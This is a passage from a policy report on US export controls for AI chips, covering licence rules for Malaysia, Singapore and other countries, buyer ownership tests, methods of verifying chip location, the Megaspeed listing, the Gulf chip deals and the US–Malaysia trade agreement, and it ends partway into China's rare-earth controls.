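Only the last of these is aimed at wrongdoers. A lower status could disrupt ordinary trade the most, because a country's place in the BIS groups affects which licence exceptions its companies can use for many goods besides chips. Much also depends on what BIS counts as tolerating evasion. A government might investigate slowly because it lacks staff or because it would rather not know, and the two can look the same to US officials. Singapore's government has already said that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

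### Why a US headquarters matters

The five-country requirement exempts sales to buyers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. For these sales, the seller must file reports but does not need a licence.

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each order 5,000 of the same chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor. They may have the same electricity price and the same customers, but Microsoft's supplier can ship as soon as the chips are ready, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence, wait, and perhaps accept conditions or a refusal. Even if BIS eventually approves every application, the Malaysian company can't promise its customers a delivery date with the same confidence, and a bank that lends against future rental income will notice that.

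US cloud companies were already better placed to pay for expansion. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that they finance the American build-out from their own cash flow, bonds and private credit. Data centres they built for themselves made up 48% of live US capacity in June 2026, she reports. The model she describes in Southeast Asia is different, with Chinese tenants dominating the market for rented computing power. A local operator that depends on those tenants now needs US permission both to import its chips and to rent out large numbers of them.

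The exemption does not free American companies from the data-centre control. Microsoft, for example, would still need a licence to supply a Hangzhou company with more than 12 million TPP from Johor.

Some local companies can still benefit from the exemption, such as a Malaysian landlord that leases a building to an American cloud company importing its own chips. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if a Malaysian company buys the chips and rents all of them to an American AI developer. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". The developer is an end user in the everyday sense, but the Malaysian company receives and runs the chips, and BIS has long treated renting out computing power as a service rather than a transfer of the chips. An operator would be wise to ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

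The exemption has a reasonable security rationale. An American parent company has assets and managers within reach of US courts, and BIS can demand its records without asking another government for help. But a US headquarters does not rule out diversion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that in 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the Californian server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. And a well-run Malaysian company with no Chinese customers poses little risk, but it can earn the exemption only by finding an American owner.

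Hmaidi and Chang report that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required US cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The 2026 exemption is more generous to these companies because it depends on reporting, not on where they keep the rest of their chips.

### Who owns the buyer

Exporters have to apply several ownership tests, which can give different answers for the same company:

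| Test | What the seller looks for | Consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau, China or another D:5 country | AI chips need a licence, wherever the buyer operates | In force |
| Entity List | BIS has listed the buyer or another party to the sale by name | In most cases everything subject to the EAR needs a licence | In force |
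| Affiliates rule | Listed companies own 50% or more of the buyer | The buyer faces the same limits as its listed owner | Suspended |
| Ownership checks under the remote access rule | Anyone from Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls part of the buyer | The seller must look more closely | In force |

Before the affiliates rule of September 2025, a company that BIS had not named was generally free of the Entity List's limits, even if a listed company owned all of it. Under the rule, sellers add up the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed Chinese company owned 30% of a cloud firm headquartered in Jakarta and another owned 25%, the firm would count as listed. The headquarters test would probably not cover it, because it is based in Jakarta and has no majority owner.

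The rule also covers more goods than the headquarters test. That test matters for AI chips, while under the rule a listed company's affiliate could need a licence even for office laptops.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the rule's one-year suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The Jakarta firm can therefore still buy ordinary American goods without a licence, although a careful seller would treat its owners as a warning sign. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two governments. That would make the rule's future depend more on trade talks than on the risk of diversion, and companies have only a few weeks to prepare if the talks go badly.

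Preparing takes a lot of work because BIS does not publish a list of affiliates, so each seller must find out who owns its customers and who owns those owners. This is fairly easy for a publicly traded company. For a private company in a country that does not make shareholder registers public, the seller may have to rely on what the customer tells it.

### Trusted buyers and warning signs

BIS can also approve a buyer in advance. In 2024 it opened its "validated end user" programme to data centres. An operator submits details of its owners, customers and security. Once US officials approve the operator, sellers can ship to it without a licence for each order. Avellar and Grunewald note that approved data centres must keep an inventory log and report twice a year.

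The AI Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, would have expanded this programme and split it in two. Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could have applied for one approval that covered most of the world, while companies from the middle tier would have needed a separate approval for each country.

Malaysian and Singaporean operators had little reason to seek approval when they could buy chips without a licence. Approval could now save them months on every order, if BIS keeps the programme open to them and has the staff to review their applications. Large operators would benefit most because they can afford the paperwork and the security. A company that rents out a few hundred chips may find it easier to apply for one licence at a time.

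Most buyers have no advance approval, so the seller has to judge them. In its general "Know Your Customer" guidance and in a May 2025 notice about AI chips, BIS tells exporters to look out for signs such as these:

- The buyer won't explain what it will do with the chips, or its explanation doesn't fit its business.
- The buyer has little or no track record, or started ordering advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls.
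- The data centre can't show that it has enough power and cooling for the servers.
- The buyer turns down installation or maintenance that a customer would normally want.
- The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder.

None of these warning signs proves wrongdoing. Many honest AI companies, for example, are less than four years old. But a warning sign obliges the exporter to ask questions, and Avellar and Grunewald stress that exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding information that might be inconvenient. The question about power is probably the most useful, because the answer is hard to fake. An operator that really plans to run a hundred servers will have a contract for the electricity.

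Such checks get weaker as chips change hands. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers. The server makers may sell to one of a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" of it. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, but BIS may then need help from the foreign government to see the reseller's records.

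### What inspectors and auditors can verify

Screening before a sale depends largely on what people promise. To find out whether they kept their promises, somebody has to check afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald compared ten ways of doing this that the US government or industry could put in place within about a year. They rated each for effectiveness and for how much access it requires. These are the main ones:

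| Method | What it can show | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Whether the chips are in the building | High | Invasive |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | High | Not invasive |
| Asking a buyer at short notice to return some chips | Whether the buyer still has them | High | Relatively invasive |
| Video inspection | Whether the chips are in the building | Medium | Relatively invasive |
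| Tracing shipping documents | Whether the recorded route matches the licence | Low | Not invasive |
| Thorough customer checks | Who the buyer is and who owns it | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing the stated use with the buyer's business | Whether the stated use is plausible | Low | Not invasive |
| Auditing the computing power a cloud company supplies | Who has access to how much | Medium | Relatively invasive |

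These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates. All the methods rated "high" concern location, and neither of the methods for checking use is rated above "medium". This is a problem for the November 2026 rule, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor does not move them. An operator could therefore break the rule while keeping every chip where the licence requires.

Before a site inspection, the operator sends the inspectors its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will show them round. During the visit, the inspectors compare serial numbers with the list and test whether the machines work. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the servers in a large data centre are missing, checking 60 random entries on the list has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only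 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 45%.

The inspectors also need a reliable list of chips to start from. BIS can tell from licences and export filings how many chips sellers have shipped to a place, but not what is there today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory log. Approved data centres already have to keep one, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to other buyers. This would cost operators little, since most already keep such a log.

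The shortage of staff is a bigger problem. Inspections are slow and expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau for the 2027 financial year, which they think would help but not be enough. They suggest keeping site visits for high-risk cases and letting BIS accredit private auditors for much of the rest. No accreditation system exists yet. If operators chose and paid their own auditors, BIS would also have to prevent lenient auditors from taking all the business from strict ones.

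**Location checks on chips.** A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than about 200 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because a delay of 40 milliseconds might mean that the chip is in Shanghai or that it is in Johor on a congested network. Even a fast response may not show whether the chip is in Singapore or Johor,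 although moving it between them is a reexport.

The method costs little because recent chips can already prove their identity. It works only once a chip is running and connected, so it provides almost no information about chips in a warehouse or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a constant first check, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong.

**Customer records.** Shipping documents can show whether an American company sold directly to a forbidden customer, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that they would be much use against anyone sophisticated. For rentals, an auditor can compare the cloud company's contracts with its records of how many chips each customer could use, which is close to what the data-centre control requires. When the study first appeared in August 2026, checks on cloud customers were proposed in case BIS began to regulate cloud access,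 which it did three months later.

An audit of this kind can establish who rented 800 H200s, but to learn what the customer used them for, an auditor would need to see its programs or data, which few customers would accept.

### The Chip Security Act

Some members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else or been tampered with.

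No such requirement seems to have been in force by August 2026, when Avellar and Grunewald listed reply timing among the methods that nobody yet used to verify export controls. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers were trying in mid-November to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether the Chip Security Act is one of them.

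Nvidia argued publicly in 2025 against building "kill switches" or hidden access into chips, because attackers could exploit them and customers would lose trust. A location check requires neither. It measures a delay and can't turn a chip off. But a buyer in Jakarta may reasonably wonder whether a chip that reports to a server chosen by the US government will later have to do more. The stronger objection to the bill is that a location check addresses smuggled chips but not rented ones.

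### What screening missed at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, shows how a large buyer could get through all of these checks, though much about the case is still unproven. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made chip deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into the matter and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products.

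*US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), AiSeek's summary of news coverage, reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. It also reports that US and Singaporean officials carried out a site check in June and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS saw a significant risk that the seven were helping to divert advanced chips or would do so later. BIS did not say that any diversion had taken place, and the law does not require it to. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments made the decision. Sellers now need a licence to supply the seven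 companies with anything subject to the EAR, including spare parts, and BIS will apply a presumption of denial to applications. Because the affiliates rule was suspended, listing Megaspeed alone would not automatically have covered companies it owned, so BIS had to name each one. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that both the US and the Singaporean investigations were continuing on 24 November.

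Whatever the investigators find, the earlier rules gave US officials few chances to examine Megaspeed before it received its chips. Singapore was not a destination that required a licence. The headquarters test depends on whether a buyer has a Chinese parent, and Megaspeed presented itself as a Singaporean company. Renting chips to Chinese customers was lawful, so having many such customers was no reason to stop a sale. Unless a seller found a warning sign and acted on it, the chips could ship without any official seeing the order.

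More than a year passed between the site check and the listing. If the allegations are true, Megaspeed kept its access to most American goods for a long time after the check, although Nvidia had stopped supplying it. If they are false, the company spent that time under suspicion without a finding and has now lost its access anyway.

The Megaspeed case is the best argument for the five-country requirement, although Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS did not name the company as a reason for the rule. Orders like Megaspeed's would now need a licence, so officials could ask who the customers were before the chips left the factory. But they would still be relying on the buyer's answers, and BIS, already overstretched, would also have to read applications from every honest operator in the five countries.

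## Commitments in agreements and partner countries' own laws

US export rules do not govern whose equipment foreign companies buy, apart from the warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. Yet the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove its Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Companies and governments make such promises because they want something that US officials can grant or refuse, such as a chip licence, a lower tariff or help with financing.

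A promise can concern Chinese supply or Chinese access. G42 gave up Chinese supply when it agreed to stop using Chinese equipment. A company that only promises to keep Chinese customers away from its Nvidia chips restricts Chinese access, and it can go on buying from Huawei. Most of the published commitments concern access:

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who can enforce it? | Does it exclude Chinese supply? | Does it restrict Chinese access? |
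|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's promises before the Microsoft deal (2024) | Yes | Microsoft, and the US government through chip licences | Yes, within G42 | Yes |
| Chip approvals for the Gulf states (2025–2026) | Yes, as conditions of approval | BIS | Not in the published terms | Yes |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement (2025) | Only once it is in force | Each government, under its own law | Not directly | Yes |
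| Pax Silica declaration (2025) | No | Nobody | No, though it favours trusted suppliers | Only as a shared aim |
| American AI Exports Program (2025–2026) | On the sellers that join | US Commerce Department | From most of the package, but not from the buyer's other systems | Through the ordinary export rules |
| Malaysia's permit rule (2025) | Yes | Malaysian authorities | No | Yes, when chips leave or pass through Malaysia |
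| US allies' export laws | Yes | Each ally's government | No | For chips, but rarely for rented computing power |

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 is the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. G42 had worked with Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies. From November 2023 it needed US permission for advanced chips, because BIS had extended the chip controls to the UAE.

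In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". The following month the chair of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. By February G42 had said it had sold its investments in China, and on 16 April Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company.

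CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports that the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on condition that G42 cut its ties with Chinese engineers as well as Chinese technology firms. No statute had required G42 to do this.

Microsoft said that the partnership was backed by a binding agreement that included assurances to both governments, but it did not publish the text with its announcement, so outsiders can't easily tell which products counted as Chinese, when G42 had to finish removing them or who would check. For example, a server assembled in Taiwan with Chinese power supplies might or might not have been acceptable. Microsoft could presumably enforce the terms as a party to the contract. The US government could more simply refuse the next chip licence.

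The promise bound one company, and the UAE as a whole did not stop buying from China. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis, states that the UAE accepted a US condition to remove Huawei equipment. But Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported in 2025 that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were both still present in the country. Most likely, the condition applied only to the companies and buildings receiving American chips, so a bank in Dubai, for example, could still rent computing power from Alibaba.

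### Later chip approvals in the Gulf

CEPA writes that the Microsoft deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied security conditions to buyers around the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE during the president's Gulf tour. It disclosed few of the terms, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggests that some may not yet be settled.

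The first large approvals followed in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If all were GB300s, they would total 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the standard three-year quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country. The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but did not publish a list of those requirements.

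In July 2026 BIS went further for the UAE with a rule that lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The rule kept the licence requirement for everyone else in the UAE, including government-owned companies that BIS has not approved.

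BIS set an unusual deadline for the two Emirati AI companies, which must apply to keep their approved status if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027. BIS did not explain what "become U.S. companies" involves. If it means incorporating in the United States, both would become "US persons" under the EAR, and American courts and officials would have much more power over them. That could constrain G42 more than a promise about its suppliers would.

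BIS mentions no condition about Chinese equipment in its explanation of the rule, although each company's entry on the approved list can include limits specific to that company. Approval does not override the controls based on end use and end user, so an approved company that wanted to rent many chips to a customer in Hangzhou would still have to comply with them.

In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) object that it is unclear what the United States got in return. BIS points to the UAE's help against Iran, its export-control system and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Most of these reasons to reward an ally have little to do with how well a data centre in Abu Dhabi screens its customers.

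The most recent deal is with Qatar. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can receive up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. The terms cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. All the conditions the department described concern who can reach the chips, and it did not mention removing Chinese equipment.

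The administration also considered making bargains of this kind a general rule. Fudan University's account, which relies on leaked details in the American press, describes a draft with three levels:

- Orders below about 1,000 GB300s would have had fairly light requirements.
- Larger orders would have needed the US government's approval before the buyer could seek a licence.
- For more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

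The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, had agreed that it could limit the spread of the technology, but worried that the administration would use worldwide licensing to gain leverage over allies rather than to protect security. The Gulf deals partly support that worry, since investment in the United States is a prominent part of them.

### The US–Malaysia trade agreement

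Malaysia's commitments are much easier to examine because the two governments published them. President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. They signed it mainly to settle tariffs, but it also has a section on economic and national security.

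Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls" that the United States has in force and to prevent backfilling, in which Malaysian companies would sell China what American companies no longer can. Malaysia also agreed to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies on the US Entity List. Malaysia would do all this through its own laws and regulations, so the article does not bind Malaysian companies directly.

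Article 5.1 deals with imports. If the United States restricts a good or service from another country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree a timetable for one. The measure has to address a "shared" economic or security concern.

Article 5.1 is the more likely route to excluding Chinese supply. If the United States banned imports of Chinese AI servers and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to restrict them too, provided both governments saw the servers as a security problem. Without such a notification, the article does not stop a company in Johor from buying them.

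Malaysian politicians disagreed about how far the duty goes. Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns* quotes trade minister Zafrul Aziz as saying Malaysia would act only "if necessary" and only on a problem both countries share. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called Article 5.1 the "most damaging clause" and argued that Malaysia would have to copy any US ban on Chinese imports.

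Azmin's reading leaves out the word "shared", but Zafrul's is too relaxed. The article does not contain the words "if necessary", and it gives no test for deciding whether a concern is shared. If the US government insisted that a concern was shared, Malaysia would have to refuse openly and risk retaliation. Yin (2025), in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, also reads the agreement as obliging Malaysia to mirror US restrictions on shared threats, and warns that it could leave the country less room to set its own industrial policy. USTR's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, is milder than the agreement's text and refers only to "cooperating on export controls".

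It is less clear whether Article 5.2 covers Huawei's Ascend chips. General Prohibition 10 is part of the US export controls, and BIS believes these chips probably involve a violation. An American negotiator could argue that "all" controls include this one, so Malaysia must discourage use of the chips. Malaysia could reply that the sentence in Article 5.2 concerns what its companies sell, because it later refers to backfilling.

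Malaysia's reply is the more natural reading of the agreement, partly because another provision explicitly excludes some suppliers. Article 5.3 bars Malaysia from buying nuclear reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from "certain countries" unless it has no comparable alternative. The negotiators included no similar restriction for AI servers.

The agreement has been signed, but it enters into force only 60 days after the two governments notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agree on. It is unclear whether they have exchanged these notices. Malaysia is not bound by these articles until the agreement is in force.

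Malaysia's reasons for completing the process have also weakened. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The agreement gave Malaysia a reduced rate under that tariff scheme and allows the United States to restore the original rate if Malaysia signs certain trade deals with other countries. The United States can still impose tariffs under other laws, and the agreement expressly allows this.

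Even if it were in force, the agreement would have no court or arbitration panel. A government that thinks the other has broken it can "take action" under its own law, after consulting the other when practicable. In practice, the United States could raise tariffs or treat Malaysian chip applications less favourably. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

The agreement also allows, but does not require, the US government to reward cooperation when it applies its export controls. Malaysia promised to support those controls, but thirteen months after the signing, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the country on its list of five that need licences for AI chips.

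### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a broader and looser arrangement. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to build AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to data centres, among countries that trust each other. Early signatories of its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026.

The declaration is a political statement and not a treaty, so no member can take another to court over it. Members aim to reduce risky dependence on single suppliers and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", but they do not promise to remove Chinese equipment. A member could sign the declaration and still order Huawei servers, though this would cause diplomatic friction.

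Membership may still bring benefits. In August 2026 the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). If members' goods move faster than other countries', companies will have a reason to buy from members even without a ban.

Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Qatar received its large chip deal ten months after joining, while Singapore, one of the first signatories, ended up on the same licence list as Malaysia. BIS seems to have given more weight to the risk of diversion than to Singapore's signature.

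### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program is meant to compete with Chinese suppliers by offering foreign buyers a complete American system. President Trump ordered it on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320. The Commerce Department then asked companies how the programme should work, with comments due by 28 November, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department announced a call for proposals on 16 March 2026 in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

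Applicants had from 1 April to 30 June to form groups of companies, or consortia, and propose "full-stack" packages. Each package had to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data, models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). They are strict about Chinese participation, with some room for hardware:

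| Part of the package | Rule on Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Lead company | Must be American, with no foreign parent |
| Members, subcontractors and local partners | May not be based in China or have a Chinese majority owner |
| Models | May not come from a Chinese developer, even if anyone can download them |
| Hardware | Applicants must disclose products from Chinese suppliers |

The rules refer to "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China. They are slightly inconsistent about hardware. They bar Chinese subcontractors but require applicants to list any hardware that Chinese companies provide, which would be pointless if no such hardware were allowed. The department probably wanted to allow some Chinese parts, such as cables or power equipment, while keeping the option to object.

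The department also presumes that a package has enough American content if US manufacturing accounts for at least 51% of the hardware's value. That share may be hard to reach because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the expensive chips and memory. A package that falls short can still win approval on national-interest grounds. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in packages for its own country. For example, a South Korean chip designer could be the main hardware supplier in a package for South Korea but not in one for Brazil.

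None of these rules binds the buyer. A ministry in Jakarta could choose an American package for its hospitals and run its tax office on Huawei servers. Because the call for proposals allows individual sales to include fewer than five layers, it could also take only part of a package and run a Chinese model on the American hardware. A seller might ask for exclusivity in its own contract, but the programme does not require it to.

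The department had received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. The American software company Salesforce leads one of them, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The consortium's package runs AI agents on Salesforce's own models and those of other companies. American diplomats will show buyers the packages as a "menu". From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals that do not include every layer.

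A chosen consortium can get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licences and referrals for federal loans, but the department guarantees neither a licence nor financing. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Salesforce's selection illustrates their concern, because the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it had little need for a new programme to reach foreign customers.

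Faster licensing could matter more now that sellers need licences for Malaysia and the other four countries on the BIS list. If a designated package arrived in Johor months before an ordinary order of the same chips, many buyers would take the package, which contains no Chinese models. The programme could then reduce Chinese sales without an exclusivity clause. The first packages are less than three weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether this will happen.

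### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has also acted under its own law. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export powerful American AI chips, to unload them and send them on to another country (transshipment), or to move them through Malaysia (transit), according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. The rule relies on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the government control unlisted goods when somebody knows or suspects that a buyer will misuse them. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand.

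If a dealer in Penang wants to send fifty H200 servers to Shenzhen, it now needs permission from both the US and Malaysian governments. The Malaysian requirement closes a practical gap in enforcement, because Malaysian officials can stop the shipment and prosecute the dealer in Malaysia, where BIS has no police powers. But they would be enforcing Malaysian law, and could in principle permit a shipment that the US would refuse.

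The rule covers "US-origin" chips, which presumably means chips from American companies, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. It doesn't cover Huawei's chips, imports, or remote access. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor never leaves the country, so Malaysia can comply fully with its own rule and still host the rentals that BIS restricted in November 2026.

Fulcrum takes the rule as a sign that Malaysia preferred tighter controls to a reputation as a weak link. It says Malaysia moved faster than its neighbours. Singapore already had strong export controls, while Thailand was more exposed. In May 2026, US authorities publicly named a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI plans and alleged that it had helped send billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

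Fulcrum argues that many governments in the region lack the staff and expertise to trace who owns a buyer, and that this limits them more than a lack of political will. If so, the existence of a permit rule is a poor guide to how many shipments Malaysia will stop.

### What US allies can control

Richer allies have more staff but often narrower laws. In early 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS compared the powers of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with those of the United States in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. It found that they could generally put chips and chipmaking machines on a control list, but mostly had no equivalent of the broader American powers:

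| US power | What allies had in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Put a product on a control list | Generally available, even without international agreement |
| Control foreign-made goods that depend on national technology | No meaningful equivalent |
| Restrict named companies | None in the EU except through sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Restrict goods because of their use | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
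| Restrict services by companies and citizens | Only for weapons of mass destruction |

Most allies built their export laws around international agreements on weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main agreement on technology with civilian and military uses, adds a product to its control list only if every member agrees, and Russia is a member. CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years. Allies that want to move faster have to use national powers. The Netherlands did this for chipmaking machines in June 2023, under an EU provision that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security. Japan used a 1949 law to control 23 types of equipment.

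Acting separately gave Chinese companies time to stock up. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls started in July and the Netherlands' in September. Chinese companies' imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, mostly from those two countries.

A control that covers only exports from the home country is also easy to avoid. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on certain chemicals going to South Korea, and Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries there. An equivalent American rule could have still applied to the technology once it was in South Korea, but Japan had no power to extend its controls that way.

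For AI chips, the gap matters most in rentals. Germany could require a licence to ship H200s to China, but it would find it much harder to stop a Frankfurt operator from renting the same chips to a company in Shenzhen. The allies' controls on services covered only weapons of mass destruction, so a rental for ordinary commercial AI would normally fall outside them, unless Germany has since changed its law. The American remote access rule applies in Frankfurt partly because no German rule covers such rentals.

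CSIS blames the law only in part. Japan and the Netherlands found the powers they needed once they decided to act, so political will also mattered. The US exemptions for countries that adopt similar controls give other allies a reason to act too.

These export laws do not stop anyone from buying Chinese equipment. Governments that want it removed use other powers, usually telecoms-security laws. For example, the United Kingdom has ordered mobile operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. That order does not cover Huawei's Ascend servers in a private data centre.

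## China's own rules and its countermeasures

A data-centre operator in Singapore can follow every US chip rule and still break Chinese rules. China's export controls on rare earths can apply to goods made in foreign factories, although the government has suspended these controls until 10 January 2027. Its anti-sanctions laws penalise companies, including some outside China, for carrying out foreign restrictions against Chinese firms. Those laws are in force, but the government has seldom used them. China also limits which AI chips its own data centres may buy.

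### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines most of the world's supply. Manufacturers use small amounts of them in strong magnets for motors and hard drives. Chip factories use some of them as "targets". A machine knocks atoms off these pieces of metal to coat a wafer with a thin film.

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced controls on rare earths, lithium batteries, very hard materials and related technology. The law firm White & Case notes in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* that China had never before used export controls to require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for shipments between two foreign countries. The main terms are in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which covers certain magnets and targets, and parts containing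 those magnets. "Foreign" in the notice includes Taiwan and Hong Kong, so it would apply to TSMC's suppliers.

A company outside mainland China would need a Chinese permit to export a listed item to another place outside China in any of these cases:

- The company made the item abroad, and listed Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of its value.
- The company made the item abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets.
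- The item itself comes from China.

The English translation of the technology test can be read as requiring Chinese rare earths as well as Chinese technology. In the Chinese text, the words for "originally produced in China" describe the technology, so a magnet made from Australian ore could be covered if the factory used a Chinese process.

The value test resembles the US de minimis rule, with a much lower limit:

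Chinese rare-earth share (%) = 100 × value of listed Chinese rare earths ÷ value of the item

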